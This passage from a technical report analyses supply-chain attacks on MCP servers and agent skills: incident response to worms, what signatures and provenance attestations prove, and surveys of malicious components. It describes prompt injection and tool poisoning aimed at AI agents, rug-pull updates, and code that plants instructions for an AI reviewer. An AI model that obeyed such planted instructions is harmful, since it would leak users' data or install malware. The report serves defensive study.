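2. **Keep the evidence.** Copy the disk, and export the logs of GitHub, the package registries and any connected services before they expire. The copy should include the agent's session histories and old lockfiles. Because of the delay in worms such as SANDWORM_MODE, the search for the original installation should go back well beyond the first suspicious event.
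3. **Remove every reload point.** Stop the background service first, then work through the table above. Check all branches of shared repositories and warn colleagues who have cloned them.
4. **Revoke the tokens.** Do this from a clean computer. Snyk puts npm publishing tokens first, followed by GitHub tokens and then cloud credentials, since the first two let the worm spread to other people. Do not put the new tokens on the old machine.
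5. **Rebuild.** Install the operating system again and restore documents, but leave out old settings folders and caches. Add the MCP servers again from reviewed lockfiles.

The third and fifth steps overlap on purpose. Cleaning removes the reload points that researchers know about, but code with the user's privileges could have left others. Rebuilding removes those from the machine, but someone still has to clean the copies in shared repositories. A full backup of the home directory probably contains the malicious settings too, so it also needs checking.

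Preserving evidence conflicts with limiting harm, because copying a disk can take hours and the attacker can use the tokens throughout. Kurmi advises victims to isolate and copy the machine before revoking npm tokens. But the deletion that Snyk describes depends on a reply from GitHub, which a disconnected machine cannot receive. So if a stolen token could publish a popular package, it would be reasonable to revoke it from another computer as soon as the machine is offline, provided the machine stays offline until someone has removed the service.

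Disconnecting a machine can be risky. SANDWORM_MODE included a function to destroy the user's files if the worm could neither spread nor send out data, as would happen on an isolated machine. CrowdStrike describes this function as active, but Socket and Raj both found it switched off in the samples they analysed. Someone facing an unknown worm could instead switch the machine off and use another system to copy its disk. That protects the files but loses anything held only in memory, possibly including the decrypted second stage.

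On build servers the final step is often automatic, because each job starts on a fresh machine. But the shared cache persists between jobs, as do any build jobs the worm added to the repository. The team has to remove both before giving the release process new credentials.

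## Signed tool definitions and verified builds: what they prove

Someone who rebuilds a machine after one of these worms has to reinstall their MCP servers, and will want evidence that each one comes from the right publisher and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures and build records can provide this evidence, but people often think they prove more than they do. For example, the 84 malicious TanStack releases of May 2026 all had valid attestations.

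### ETDI: a signature on the tool's definition

A fingerprint lets a host notice that a tool definition has changed, but not who changed it. *ETDI*, a 2025 proposal by Manish Bhatt, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Idan Habler, adds the publisher's signature and a version number. For the email server from the first section, it would work like this:

1. The mail company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and distributes the public key to hosts, for example through a trusted registry.
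2. The company writes a full definition of send_email, with the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions, and signs all of it together.
3. The host receives the signed definition and checks the signature before the user or the model sees the tool. If the signature is missing or invalid, the host can hide the tool, show a warning or refuse to run it.
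4. The host looks up what the user approved earlier. A new tool needs approval, and so does a higher version number. The host also asks again if the version number is the same but the definition's hash is different.
5. After approval, the host stores the version, the hash and the permissions for the next comparison.

If a tool definition's hash changes but its version number does not, ETDI's sample code logs the change as tampering. But the host compares the hashes only after verifying the signature, so an outsider cannot have altered the definition in transit. Someone with the private key must have signed two different definitions under the same version number, which ETDI forbids. The sample code lets the user approve the changed tool, but a cautious host would refuse it outright.

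The sample code also doesn't specify what happens when a server presents an older version than the one the user approved. Old signatures stay valid, so if version 1.2 of send_email had a flaw that version 1.3 fixed, an attacker who controlled the connection could present version 1.2 again. Hosts should probably block the older version unless the user has asked to go back to it.

The signature check would not catch a rug pull that the paper itself describes. A user approves a wallpaper tool that is allowed to go online and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, the provider changes the tool's code so that it also uploads financial documents, but keeps the name and version number. The definition is the same, so its signature and hash still match, and nothing triggers a new approval request.

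Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests its service accepts and the replies it gives. That would expose some changes to the service behind the definition. However, the wallpaper service could still steal files while accepting the same requests as before.

They also propose that before each call, the host consult a policy engine that decides whether the tool may perform that action on that file or account. The engine could stop an agent from passing a private document to the wallpaper tool, but it could not stop a local program from opening the document directly. The paper acknowledges that the model works only if every access goes through the engine.

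ETDI comes with a modified copy of MCP's Python SDK as a demonstration, but no evaluation. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a December 2025 review of MCP security, still describes it as a proposal. The review also says that fixed version numbers prevent rug pulls, but they prevent only those that change a tool's definition. MCP has not adopted ETDI's central rule that a changed definition needs fresh approval.

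### Docker's catalogue: an image tied to a commit

Docker verifies code instead of tool definitions. Every local server that Docker builds for its MCP catalogue has an entry specifying one Git commit, and an automated check rejects entries without a commit. Docker builds a container image from that commit, writes the commit's hash into the image's label and signs the image. A user can check the signature against Docker's public key and read the commit's hash from the label.

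A valid signature proves that Docker built the image and recorded a specific commit as its source. A reviewer can then read the server's own code at that commit. The commit alone does not determine which library versions the image contains, and Docker's verification example identifies the image by the tag "latest", which can be moved to a different image, instead of by its digest.

Every night a program checks the servers' source repositories for newer commits and opens a pull request for each server that has one. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then review the changes. The code might contain instructions aimed at the reviewing agent, so Docker runs each agent in a container with a read-only copy of the code, no internet access and no login keys. Docker keeps only two files from the agent's output, a report and a list of risk labels. These precautions protect Docker's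 systems if an attacker manipulates the agent, but the agent could still write a favourable report.

A critical finding blocks the update, while a high or medium one produces only a warning. In December 2025 Docker's staff were reading the reports themselves, but they planned to approve most updates automatically once they had tuned the criteria. Automatic approval would reduce the workload, which can be large (a single update to Stripe's toolkit contained 23 commits), but it would also remove the person who might question a favourable report.

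Docker cites postmark-mcp's blind copy as a change that such a review should catch. By December 2025 the reviews had found ordinary errors with security consequences but nothing malicious, so no known attack had yet tested them.

The catalogue also uses icons to mark publishers as either "known publisher" or community. Docker reviews servers at both levels. The icon helps users avoid impostors, but it does not protect them if an attacker takes over the release process of a well-known project, as happened to TanStack.

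### Who owns a name in the MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry is a public list of servers and where to find them. It checks that each publisher is entitled to the name it uses. According to the registry's documentation on pkg.go.dev, a publisher who wants to list io.github.domdomegg/my-cool-mcp must log in to GitHub as domdomegg or publish from an automated job in that account's repositories. To use a name beginning with me.adamjones, the publisher must prove control of the domain adamjones.me through its DNS records or website.

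A second check links the listing to the package. An npm package must contain the server's registry name in a field called mcpName, according to Model Context Protocol. The name goes in the README file for a PyPI package and in an image label for Docker, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. Because a stranger cannot edit someone else's package, they cannot list it under their own name.

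Together, the two checks prove that whoever listed the server controls the GitHub account or domain that appears in the server's name, and that the package's publisher agreed to the listing. Neither check examines the code. Model Context Protocol leaves scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that build on the list.

An impostor could not have listed postmark-mcp under Postmark's own domain, but could have listed it under their own GitHub name. The Paperclip attacker owned getpaperclipp.com, so they could have proved control of that domain and published under com.getpaperclipp. Only a user who knew how Paperclip spells its address would have noticed the extra letter. The registry working group's duties include moderation, community flagging and incident response for listings that turn out to be harmful (Model Context Protocol's charter for the group).

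### How a package gets its attestation

Package registries have long accepted a release from anyone with the maintainer's password or access token. With trusted publishing, the maintainer instead registers an automated workflow, and the registry accepts releases from that workflow. On npm, the registration names an account, a repository and a workflow file, and optionally a deployment environment (npm's documentation on trusted publishers). The same run can also produce a provenance attestation:

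1. The workflow starts on a build service such as GitHub Actions. The service issues it a short-lived identity token that names the repository and the workflow.
2. Sigstore, a public signing service, exchanges the token for a certificate that soon expires. The workflow uses it to sign the package's hash together with details of the build.
3. The signature goes into a public log, where the maintainers can look for anything signed in their project's name.
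4. The registry receives the package and the attestation. PyPI checks the signature and refuses attestations that fail, a rule that PyPI (2024) introduced after finding that many of its older signatures were impossible to verify.
5. A user's installer, or a reviewer, can check that the package matches the signed hash and that the attestation names the expected repository.

The maintainer has no private key to store or lose. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that the company's engineers designed the PyPI version so that it could be on by default, which ruled out asking every maintainer to manage keys. According to Sigstore, a project that uses trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub workflow step gets attestations without extra work.

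Attestations are useful for exposing a release that bypassed the normal process. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* discusses an attack in which someone uploaded malicious versions of a Python project directly to PyPI. If the project had used attestations, users of a lockfile format that records them would have seen that the new releases had none. Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* reports that attestations also helped after attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics, by letting responders audit what had happened.

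npm separately signs each release with the registry's own key and names the account that published it, as *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) records. PyPI names a publisher only for uploads with an attestation. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) argues that most package systems can prove who built a package but not which registry distributed it, and counts only NuGet and Hex as exceptions. npm's registry signature seems to belong on that list too. It lets a company check that a package in its private store is one that npm distributed.

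The table sets out what each check would prove about the email server.

| Check | What a valid result proves | Who could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| ETDI signature | Someone with the publisher's key signed this definition, and it has not changed since | A publisher who changes only the code |
| Docker's image signature | Docker built this image and recorded this commit as its source | A project whose backdoor the reviewers missed |
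| MCP Registry name | The publisher controls the account or domain in the name, and the package accepts the listing | An impostor with a look-alike domain |
| npm's registry signature | npm distributed exactly this release | Any publisher on npm |
| Trusted publishing | The upload used the identity of a registered workflow | Anyone who controls that workflow or steals its token |
| Provenance attestation | The signer had the identity of the named workflow, and the package has not changed since | An attacker whose code runs inside the workflow |

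### The Paperclip package: a workflow that built nothing

The Paperclip attacker's second PyPI package, paperclip-ai, came from a public repository that contained a harmless-looking command-line tool. Zenity Labs found that the repository's workflow downloaded finished files from the project's release page and published them to PyPI through trusted publishing, instead of building the tool. The attacker had uploaded those files by hand, and they contained the credential stealer.

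Trusted publishing worked as designed here, because the attacker owned the repository and was entitled to register its workflow. Zenity does not say whether the release had an attestation. If it did, the attestation would have correctly named the repository and workflow, and a user who followed it to the source code would have found nothing wrong.

An attestation therefore connects a package to public source code only if the workflow builds from that code. A reviewer also has to read the workflow file and question any step that downloads a finished package. Rebuilding the package from source is a more thorough test. In this case, it would have produced the harmless tool, which did not match the files on PyPI.

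Legitimate packages can also fail such a comparison if their builds include, for example, the current time. Many packages offer no source to rebuild from. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that 14.7% to 42.4% of packages on npm, PyPI and the Rust and Ruby registries had no valid repository address, depending on the registry.

### TanStack: accurate attestations on malicious packages

Reading the source and the workflow file would not have been enough to catch the TanStack attack. The project was legitimate, and the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* confirms that the attacker did not change its publishing workflow. The malicious code came from a poisoned build cache and used the workflow's own identity token to publish.

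The attestations correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow, its main branch and a machine run by GitHub. A user who required exactly those values would have accepted every malicious release.

Kurmi, whose company discovered the attack, said the attestations were valid at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a framework that grades builds by how well they resist tampering. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the framework, agrees that the signatures were valid but disputes the level. npm's provenance reaches Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot plant files in another's cache and the build's own steps cannot reach the signing credentials. TanStack's release process met neither condition.

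The SLSA project concludes that a Level 3 build service would have blocked the cache poisoning. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but the conclusion follows from its published requirements. Those requirements do not cover the faulty workflow setting that first let the attacker's pull request run code in TanStack's repository. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that they did not write, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

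Other evidence did reveal the malicious releases. Kurmi compared a clean and an infected version of one package. The infected version had 124 files instead of 101, and its unpacked size was almost four times as large, mostly because of a 2.3-megabyte script outside the folders that the project normally publishes. It also had a new dependency, at an address that appeared to belong to TanStack's repository. The code was in the attacker's fork, a copy of the repository, but GitHub makes a fork's commits reachable through the original project's address.

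Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. SLSA says an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes, although standard verification tools do not check whether a run failed. The maintainers were best placed to set up such an alert.

Kurmi also found code in the worm that could produce valid attestations for other packages it infected, if the worm ran in a workflow that could request an identity token. A second attack may have had the same result, though this rests on one vendor's account. getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat* reports that on 1 June an attacker took over a GitHub account, added commits outside the normal branches and used Red Hat's existing release process to publish 32 malicious packages with valid attestations.

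In the Red Hat case, as getcommit.dev describes it, the malicious code was in the source, so even a perfectly isolated build would have packaged it. SLSA's separate levels for source code record whether a commit went through branch protection and review. A user who required both build and source records would have had grounds to reject an unreviewed commit.

### What npm changed after the attack

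On 22 May, eleven days after the TanStack attack, npm made staged publishing available to everyone. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), a workflow can now upload a package to a queue, where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Maintainers can also restrict a trusted publisher to staging, so that npm rejects direct publishing. Socket reported on plans for this feature after the attacks of 2025, so the idea predates the TanStack attack, though the attack may have hurried the release.

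With this restriction, the TanStack attacker could have used the stolen token only to queue 84 versions for a maintainer's approval. A maintainer seems unlikely to have approved an unexpected batch from failed runs. The decision is harder if malware alters a package during a successful release, because the maintainer is expecting a new version. They would have to compare its contents with the previous release to notice the change.

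Staging does not help when the publisher is the attacker. The person behind postmark-mcp would simply have approved version 1.0.16.

npm extended the system on 3 September. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that maintainers can approve a staged package only after npm's malware scan has finished. A package can also have several trusted publishing configurations, for example one for stable releases and another for test versions. A release needs to match only one of them, and a strict configuration does not restrict the others. If a team adds a staging-only configuration but forgets an older one that permits direct publishing, an attacker can still use the older one.

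GitHub recommends staging only. Its announcement describes a history of approved and rejected versions that a package's maintainers can see. Users apparently cannot see this history, so they cannot easily insist on releases that a person has approved.

The infected TanStack packages used a dependency fetched from a Git address to start the malware. Since version 11.10.0, released in February 2026, npm has had a setting that refuses to install such dependencies, and it should have blocked this one. The setting was off by default, and GitHub planned to turn it on in version 12. The May release added similar settings for packages from other web addresses or local files.

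### Stolen keys and withdrawn trust

Under ETDI, someone who stole the mail company's private key could sign a new version of send_email with a malicious description. Every host would verify the signature and ask the user to approve an update from the mail company. Many users would approve it, so the signature could make this attack more convincing than an unsigned one.

When the company discovers the theft, it has to revoke the key by telling every host to stop trusting it. ETDI's sample code doesn't include a step where the host checks for revoked keys. A second version of the scheme uses OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. An identity provider issues a signed token for each tool version and can withdraw it later. The more often hosts check for withdrawn tokens, the sooner users are protected. The paper recommends caching keys to avoid delays, but a host that relied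 on day-old information could accept a revoked tool for up to a day.

Revoking a key also invalidates the legitimate definitions that the company signed with it, so the company has to sign them again with a new key. A trustworthy record of when each signature was made would avoid some of this re-signing, because hosts could keep accepting signatures made before the theft.

Keyless signing, the method behind npm and PyPI attestations, leaves attackers much less to steal. The TanStack attacker had to use the workflow's identity while the workflow was running. Revoking the certificate afterwards helps little, because it expires soon anyway and the signature remains a correct record of which workflow identity signed the package.

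If a company still has a malicious TanStack release in its private package store, the attestation will presumably still verify. The signature shows where the package came from, so the company also has to check current malware records, such as OSV's, to see whether anyone has since found the package harmful.

The OpenJS Foundation told maintainers that npm would revoke all classic tokens, its older kind of access token, from 9 December 2025 and make new tokens that can publish packages expire within 90 days. These changes make a forgotten token from years ago useless to a thief. They would do little against a worm, since the attacker needed only six minutes to publish the TanStack releases.

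### Connectors: a signature without the code

With a connector, the mail company could sign the definition of send_email and then run any code when the tool is called. None of the checks in the table would reveal this. Docker's commit pins apply to local servers, and trusted publishing and provenance apply to packages that users download. The MCP Registry can confirm only that the mail company controls the domain in the server's name.

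Closing this gap would require evidence about the program running at that moment. For example, special hardware in the publisher's data centre could sign a hash of the program it has loaded, and the client could compare that with the hash of a reviewed build. ACLE-MCP, a September 2026 proposal cited in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), addresses trust in remote tools at runtime, using what it calls attested capability leases.

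Even a reliable hardware check would leave practical problems. The mail company would have to let outsiders review its code, which few commercial services do. The reviewed program could also pass each email to a second service that the check did not cover. For now, limiting the access granted at sign-in protects a connector's user more than any signature on its tools.

### Proposals and adoption

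Several proposals cover signatures or similar checks for MCP itself, including SEP-1766, the proposal for tool hashes. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a security extension that checks a server before the host admits it, and leaves separate monitoring software to detect later changes. Its companion proposal to the MCP project is number 2809. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) combines signed descriptions of components with public records of them.

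All these proposals require servers and hosts to change together. A publisher gains little by signing definitions that no host checks, and a host that rejected unsigned definitions today would have almost no tools to offer. Package attestations avoided much of this problem because registries and build services could introduce them without waiting for users.

Even so, *Reproducibility is Not Enough* found in August 2026 that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in the four registries had an attestation on their latest release. More encouragingly, PyPI (2025) reports in its review of the year that more than 20% of uploaded files came through trusted publishing, from over 50,000 projects.

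The first figure counts each package once, including those that nobody has updated since 2019. The second leaves those out and counts a project that releases every day hundreds of times, so a few packages can heavily skew it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* reports that in three of its samples, three packages accounted for 60% to 71% of all npm releases. Trusted publishing also does not always produce an attestation. None of these figures is specific to MCP servers.

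A team that accepted only packages with attestations would currently have to reject more than 93% of those in these registries, including many libraries that an MCP server needs. A more practical policy would be to record which packages normally have an attestation, and from which repository and workflow, then hold back any new release of those packages that lacks one or names a different source. This would catch an attacker who had stolen a maintainer's token and published directly. A new server from an unknown publisher has no earlier releases to compare with, so someone still has to read its code.

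## How common delayed payloads are in MCP servers and skills

Apparently nobody has measured how often MCP servers or skills start out clean and later turn malicious. Several security companies and one academic team have counted malicious components, but their results range from about one skill in eight to one in 600. Most of them recorded only what a component contained when they scanned it, not whether it had changed.

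### OX Security's survey of 542,207 components

*Plug and Pray*, a November 2026 report, comes closest to showing how common delayed payloads are. It was published by OX Security, the vendor that criticised MCP's launch mechanism in April. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, OX analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October and tracked suspicious ones among npm packages, PyPI packages, MCP servers and agent skills.

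OX found tool poisoning or prompt injection, meaning text that plants instructions for the model, in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged. It found code that runs at installation or when a program first loads the component in 16%. Together, these groups cover at most 38% of the flagged servers, so OX must have flagged at least 62% for some other reason.

The corresponding figures for flagged skills were 26% and 0%. The zero is unsurprising because installing a skill normally just copies files, and nothing runs until an agent acts on them. OX also found instructions to send data out in 44% of skills. This is well above 26%, so OX evidently did not count every such instruction as prompt injection. That choice seems right, since a skill for sending email has to send data out.

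None of these percentages measures how common malicious servers are. Infosecurity Magazine does not report how many components OX flagged, so 22% of flagged servers could be a few dozen or a few thousand.

OX found an identifiable source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on machines the publisher controls. If both server figures refer to the same group, at least 37% of servers had a known owner but ran code that outsiders could not check.

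An identifiable owner is also a low standard for trusting a package. Island, which sells a browser for companies, found that 92% of MCP packages with an identifiable owner did not match an organisation verified by GitHub. Island calls this a weak signal, because GitHub's verification confirms only control of a domain. It also found that 84% of packages with a known number of maintainers listed just one, so a single stolen account could let an attacker change the package.

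### What "82% malicious in the first observed version" can mean

OX's most relevant finding for delayed payloads is that 82% of the components it counted were malicious in the first version it observed. Infosecurity Magazine reports this figure in a passage about MCP servers but doesn't say which components were counted. They are most likely the MCP servers that OX flagged, though they could also be the flagged components from all four sources. They can't be all MCP servers, because most of the servers in use would then be malicious.

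On the most likely reading, OX saw a clean version before the malicious one in at most 18% of cases. The rest had no clean version to compare with, so a fingerprint stored at approval would not have helped.

The 82% may include servers that delayed their attacks. Deadbugz contained its malicious instructions from the start but withheld them for three calls. OX would have counted such a server as malicious in its first version if it had detected it from the code.

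The first version a survey observes may also not be the first one published. The first releases of postmark-mcp were clean, but a scanner that first checked the package a week later and read only the current release would have recorded it as malicious from its first observed version. A survey of npm or PyPI can avoid this error by checking older releases, if nobody has deleted them. It can't do this for a remote server, because there is no public history of the code the server ran. If a remote server turned malicious in the spring and OX first connected in July, OX would have counted it in the 82%.

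If OX saw the clean phase of only half the servers that had one, the true figure would be 36%, not 18%. The survey could also overcount. If a scanner missed a payload in one version and detected it in the next, perhaps because developers had improved the scanner in the meantime, the survey would wrongly record the payload as a later addition.

How common delayed payloads appear also depends on the period studied. OpenSourceMalware, which collects reports of malicious packages, says account takeovers made up 60% to 65% of its new records in the week of 11 May 2026. An attacker who takes over an account usually adds malware to a clean package, so most of that week's records probably concern malware added after the package was first published. The TanStack attack happened that same week, and OX began its survey only in July.

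OpenSourceMalware's records cover packages in general, mostly on npm. A typical malicious package has fewer than 10,000 downloads a week and is often an imitation with a misspelt name. A count of packages gives an imitation with no users the same weight as a hijacked library that thousands of projects depend on. Components that turn malicious in a later update could therefore be a small share of malicious components but account for a large share of the victims.

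### The ClawHub counts

The best-known figure for skills comes from Koi's audit of ClawHub. Koi examined 2,857 skills and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026).

One campaign, ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of the 341. Its skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools and updaters, and their documentation told users to install a supposed prerequisite first. On a Mac, this was Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. The harm came during set-up, and The Hacker News describes no clean earlier version of these skills. The attackers kept part of the malware on their own server, so they could have replaced that part later, but the attack did not depend on their doing so.

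Without ClawHavoc, Koi's count would be six malicious skills out of 2,522, or 0.24%. The 12% figure mostly reflects how many skills one campaign uploaded at a time when publishing on ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least a week old.

Snyk's researchers examined much the same marketplace within days of Koi and confirmed far fewer cases. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned 3,984 skills and found at least one critical problem in 534, including some skills that nobody confirmed as malicious. They checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious, but they did not have time to check them all, so 76 is a minimum for the collection.

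Snyk (2026) announced the same study under a headline that mentions "1467 Malicious Payloads". According to the announcement's text, 1,467 is the number of skills with any security problem, including careless handling of passwords, and is 19 times the number confirmed as malicious. The announcement also reports passwords or keys written into 10.9% of ClawHub skills, or more than 400, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found them in 34. It gives 10.9% for suspicious downloads too, so the figure for passwords and keys is probably a copying error.

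Later totals for ClawHub are higher. Intelligibberish's blog post *OpenClaw's Supply Chain Collapse* (2026) reports 824 malicious skills when the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills, and then 1,184 in a March count by the Chinese security company Antiy. The post describes the 1,184 as roughly one in five of all skills, but 1,184 is about 11% of 10,700. The March count may include skills that ClawHub had already removed.

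Two broader studies found much lower rates. Live in the Future, another blog, reports that the antivirus company ESET scanned nearly 900,000 unique skills and found just over 3,000 malicious ones. According to Hacker Noob Tips, the academic study by Liu and colleagues, which confirmed 157 malicious skills, began with 98,380 skills from two directories.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | What it records about delay |
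|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 12% | 335 did harm at set-up, with no later change reported |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 confirmed | 1.9% | Nothing, because it counts each skill once, whatever its versions |
| ESET | Nearly 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% | No figure reported |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 confirmed | 0.16% | Leaves out payloads that stayed dormant during the test |

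Snyk and ESET counted copies differently. Snyk counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted the skill again if someone republished it under another name or account. The researchers found one publisher with more than 40 skills built to the same pattern, and some or all of these may be among the 76. ESET counted unique skills, which should exclude exact copies but not copies with small changes.

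Duplicate listings can inflate both the number of components examined and the number judged malicious. In *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), OX's research lead describes an earlier company study in which 15,465 servers listed in five registries shared only 5,095 hostnames, the names in their internet addresses. A malicious server listed in three registries could be counted three times if duplicates aren't removed. But merging listings by hostname can undercount servers, because a hosting company may run many unrelated servers under one hostname.

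#### Skills that can change without a new version

In Snyk's study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 16 of the 76 confirmed malicious skills (about 21%) loaded instructions or code from elsewhere while in use, so their publishers could have changed what the skills did after a review. The researchers do not report how many publishers did so.

Around 2.9% of all ClawHub skills had the same feature, including some ordinary ones. The skill for Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, includes a routine that checks the forum's website for a new version every few hours and replaces the skill's own files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that Moltbook's operator could use this to send malicious instructions to all 1.5 million of its users. Nothing suggests that the operator has done so, and a count of malicious skills would rightly exclude this one, even though its update channel is fully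 working.

According to the company Noma Security, skills resist rug pulls because they are usually static files that users update by hand, unlike an MCP server set to the latest version (Help Net Security, *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, 2026). This difference is real, and delayed changes may well be rarer among skills that people have already installed. But it does not protect people who install a skill after the change, as with the Paperclip skills, or people whose skills update themselves.

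### What a scanner can establish

These counts all depend on scanners to select components for closer review. A scanner can reliably detect a known malicious program or a command that downloads and runs code, and a reviewer can then check the passage. But whether the passage is malicious often depends on its purpose, which the scanner can only infer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their scanner's detectors for critical problems recognised 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. But the confirmed skills came from those the scanner had already flagged, so the test could not measure how many malicious skills the scanner missed entirely.

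The perfect score on harmless skills also doesn't rule out false alarms on other skills. A scanner that wrongly flags 3% of harmless skills still has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100. At that rate, it would raise about 117 false alarms among the 3,908 skills that Snyk did not confirm as malicious. The rate could be higher still for ordinary skills, which are probably less well written than popular ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the results hold only for their hand-picked test set and do not guarantee security.

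The number of flagged items can fall sharply when they are checked again. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent examined MCP servers for vulnerabilities, which are flaws rather than deliberate attacks, and reported 17,558. A second agent removed obviously made-up reports, leaving just over 15,000. An agent built on a different model then checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and accepted 438, or 19%. If the sample was representative, about 2,900 of the original 17,558 would have passed all three stages. People then reviewed the remaining reports by hand.

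Scanners also miss malicious components. Pluto Security tested five public MCP scanners on malicious servers, and several reported nothing wrong. In 2026, Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past every marketplace scanner it tried.

The security firm AIR demonstrated a different kind of failure, in which the content behind a skill's link changed after review. Constantin reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's account, reached 26,000 agents. The skill's files were harmless, so even a perfect file scanner would have passed them.

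### Nine of eleven marketplaces

OX also tested whether MCP marketplaces check servers before listing them. In April 2026 it submitted a harmless trial entry to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* calls the entry a malicious proof of concept, meaning it imitated an attack to show that one was possible. According to OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, only GitHub's registry blocked it.

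The test shows that an attacker could easily have listed a server in most of these marketplaces. It does not estimate how many attackers have done so. The nine marketplaces may also differ greatly in size, but the result gives them equal weight.

Some MCP marketplaces screen servers. Docker reviews the code of the servers it builds for its catalogue, and GitHub's registry stopped OX's own entry. OX's research lead is therefore too sweeping in saying, in *Welcome to the Jungle*, that MCP marketplaces have no equivalent of Bouncer, the automated scanner that Google used for Android apps in 2012. Among skill marketplaces, ClawHub now scans every day.

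Better checks at submission would have caught ClawHavoc, whose skills pointed to malware from the start, but they would do much less against a publisher who submits a clean server and makes it malicious a week later.

An attacker can also take over the address of a server that someone else submitted. OX found that 2.3% of the 5,095 hostnames no longer worked, and that six of these belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server. A survey could have recorded such a server as harmless for years before the domain changed hands.

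### Why successful dormancy lowers the measured rate

Surveys count only the attacks their methods can detect, so the problem looks smaller when attackers hide payloads better or wait longer to deliver them. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 servers, 50 belong to attackers. Twenty of these are malicious from their first release, and the other 30 start clean and turn malicious at different times. The survey detects 18 of the first 20, but only three of the other 30 have turned malicious by the time it ends.

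| | Actual number | Number the survey finds |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious from the first release | 20 | 18 |
| Malicious after a clean start | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 50 (5% of servers) | 21 (2.1% of servers) |
| Share malicious from the first release | 40% | 86% |

The survey would report that 86% of malicious servers were malicious from the beginning, although the true share is 40%. OX's figure would be close to 82% whether most attackers act at once or most are still waiting. That doesn't make it likely that most are waiting, because an attacker gains nothing from a server while it is clean and may lose the account or the users before making it malicious.

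Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among the 98,380 they started with, or 0.16%. If their reviewers were also right about the unconfirmed skills they classified as dormant malware, the total would be about 4,000, or 4.1%. The higher figure is probably much too high, because the reviewers' categories did not include harmless skills that merely looked suspicious.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* mentions hundreds of reserved names whose skills are empty. A scanner would correctly find these skills clean, but whoever holds the names could add instructions the next day.

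Researchers could measure later changes directly by following components from publication, keeping a copy of every version and repeatedly checking remote servers through connections that make ordinary tool calls. At ESET's rate of about 0.3%, and assuming that one malicious skill in five starts clean and becomes malicious later, they would have to follow about 15,000 new skills to expect ten such cases. They would also have to monitor them for longer than the attackers were prepared to wait.
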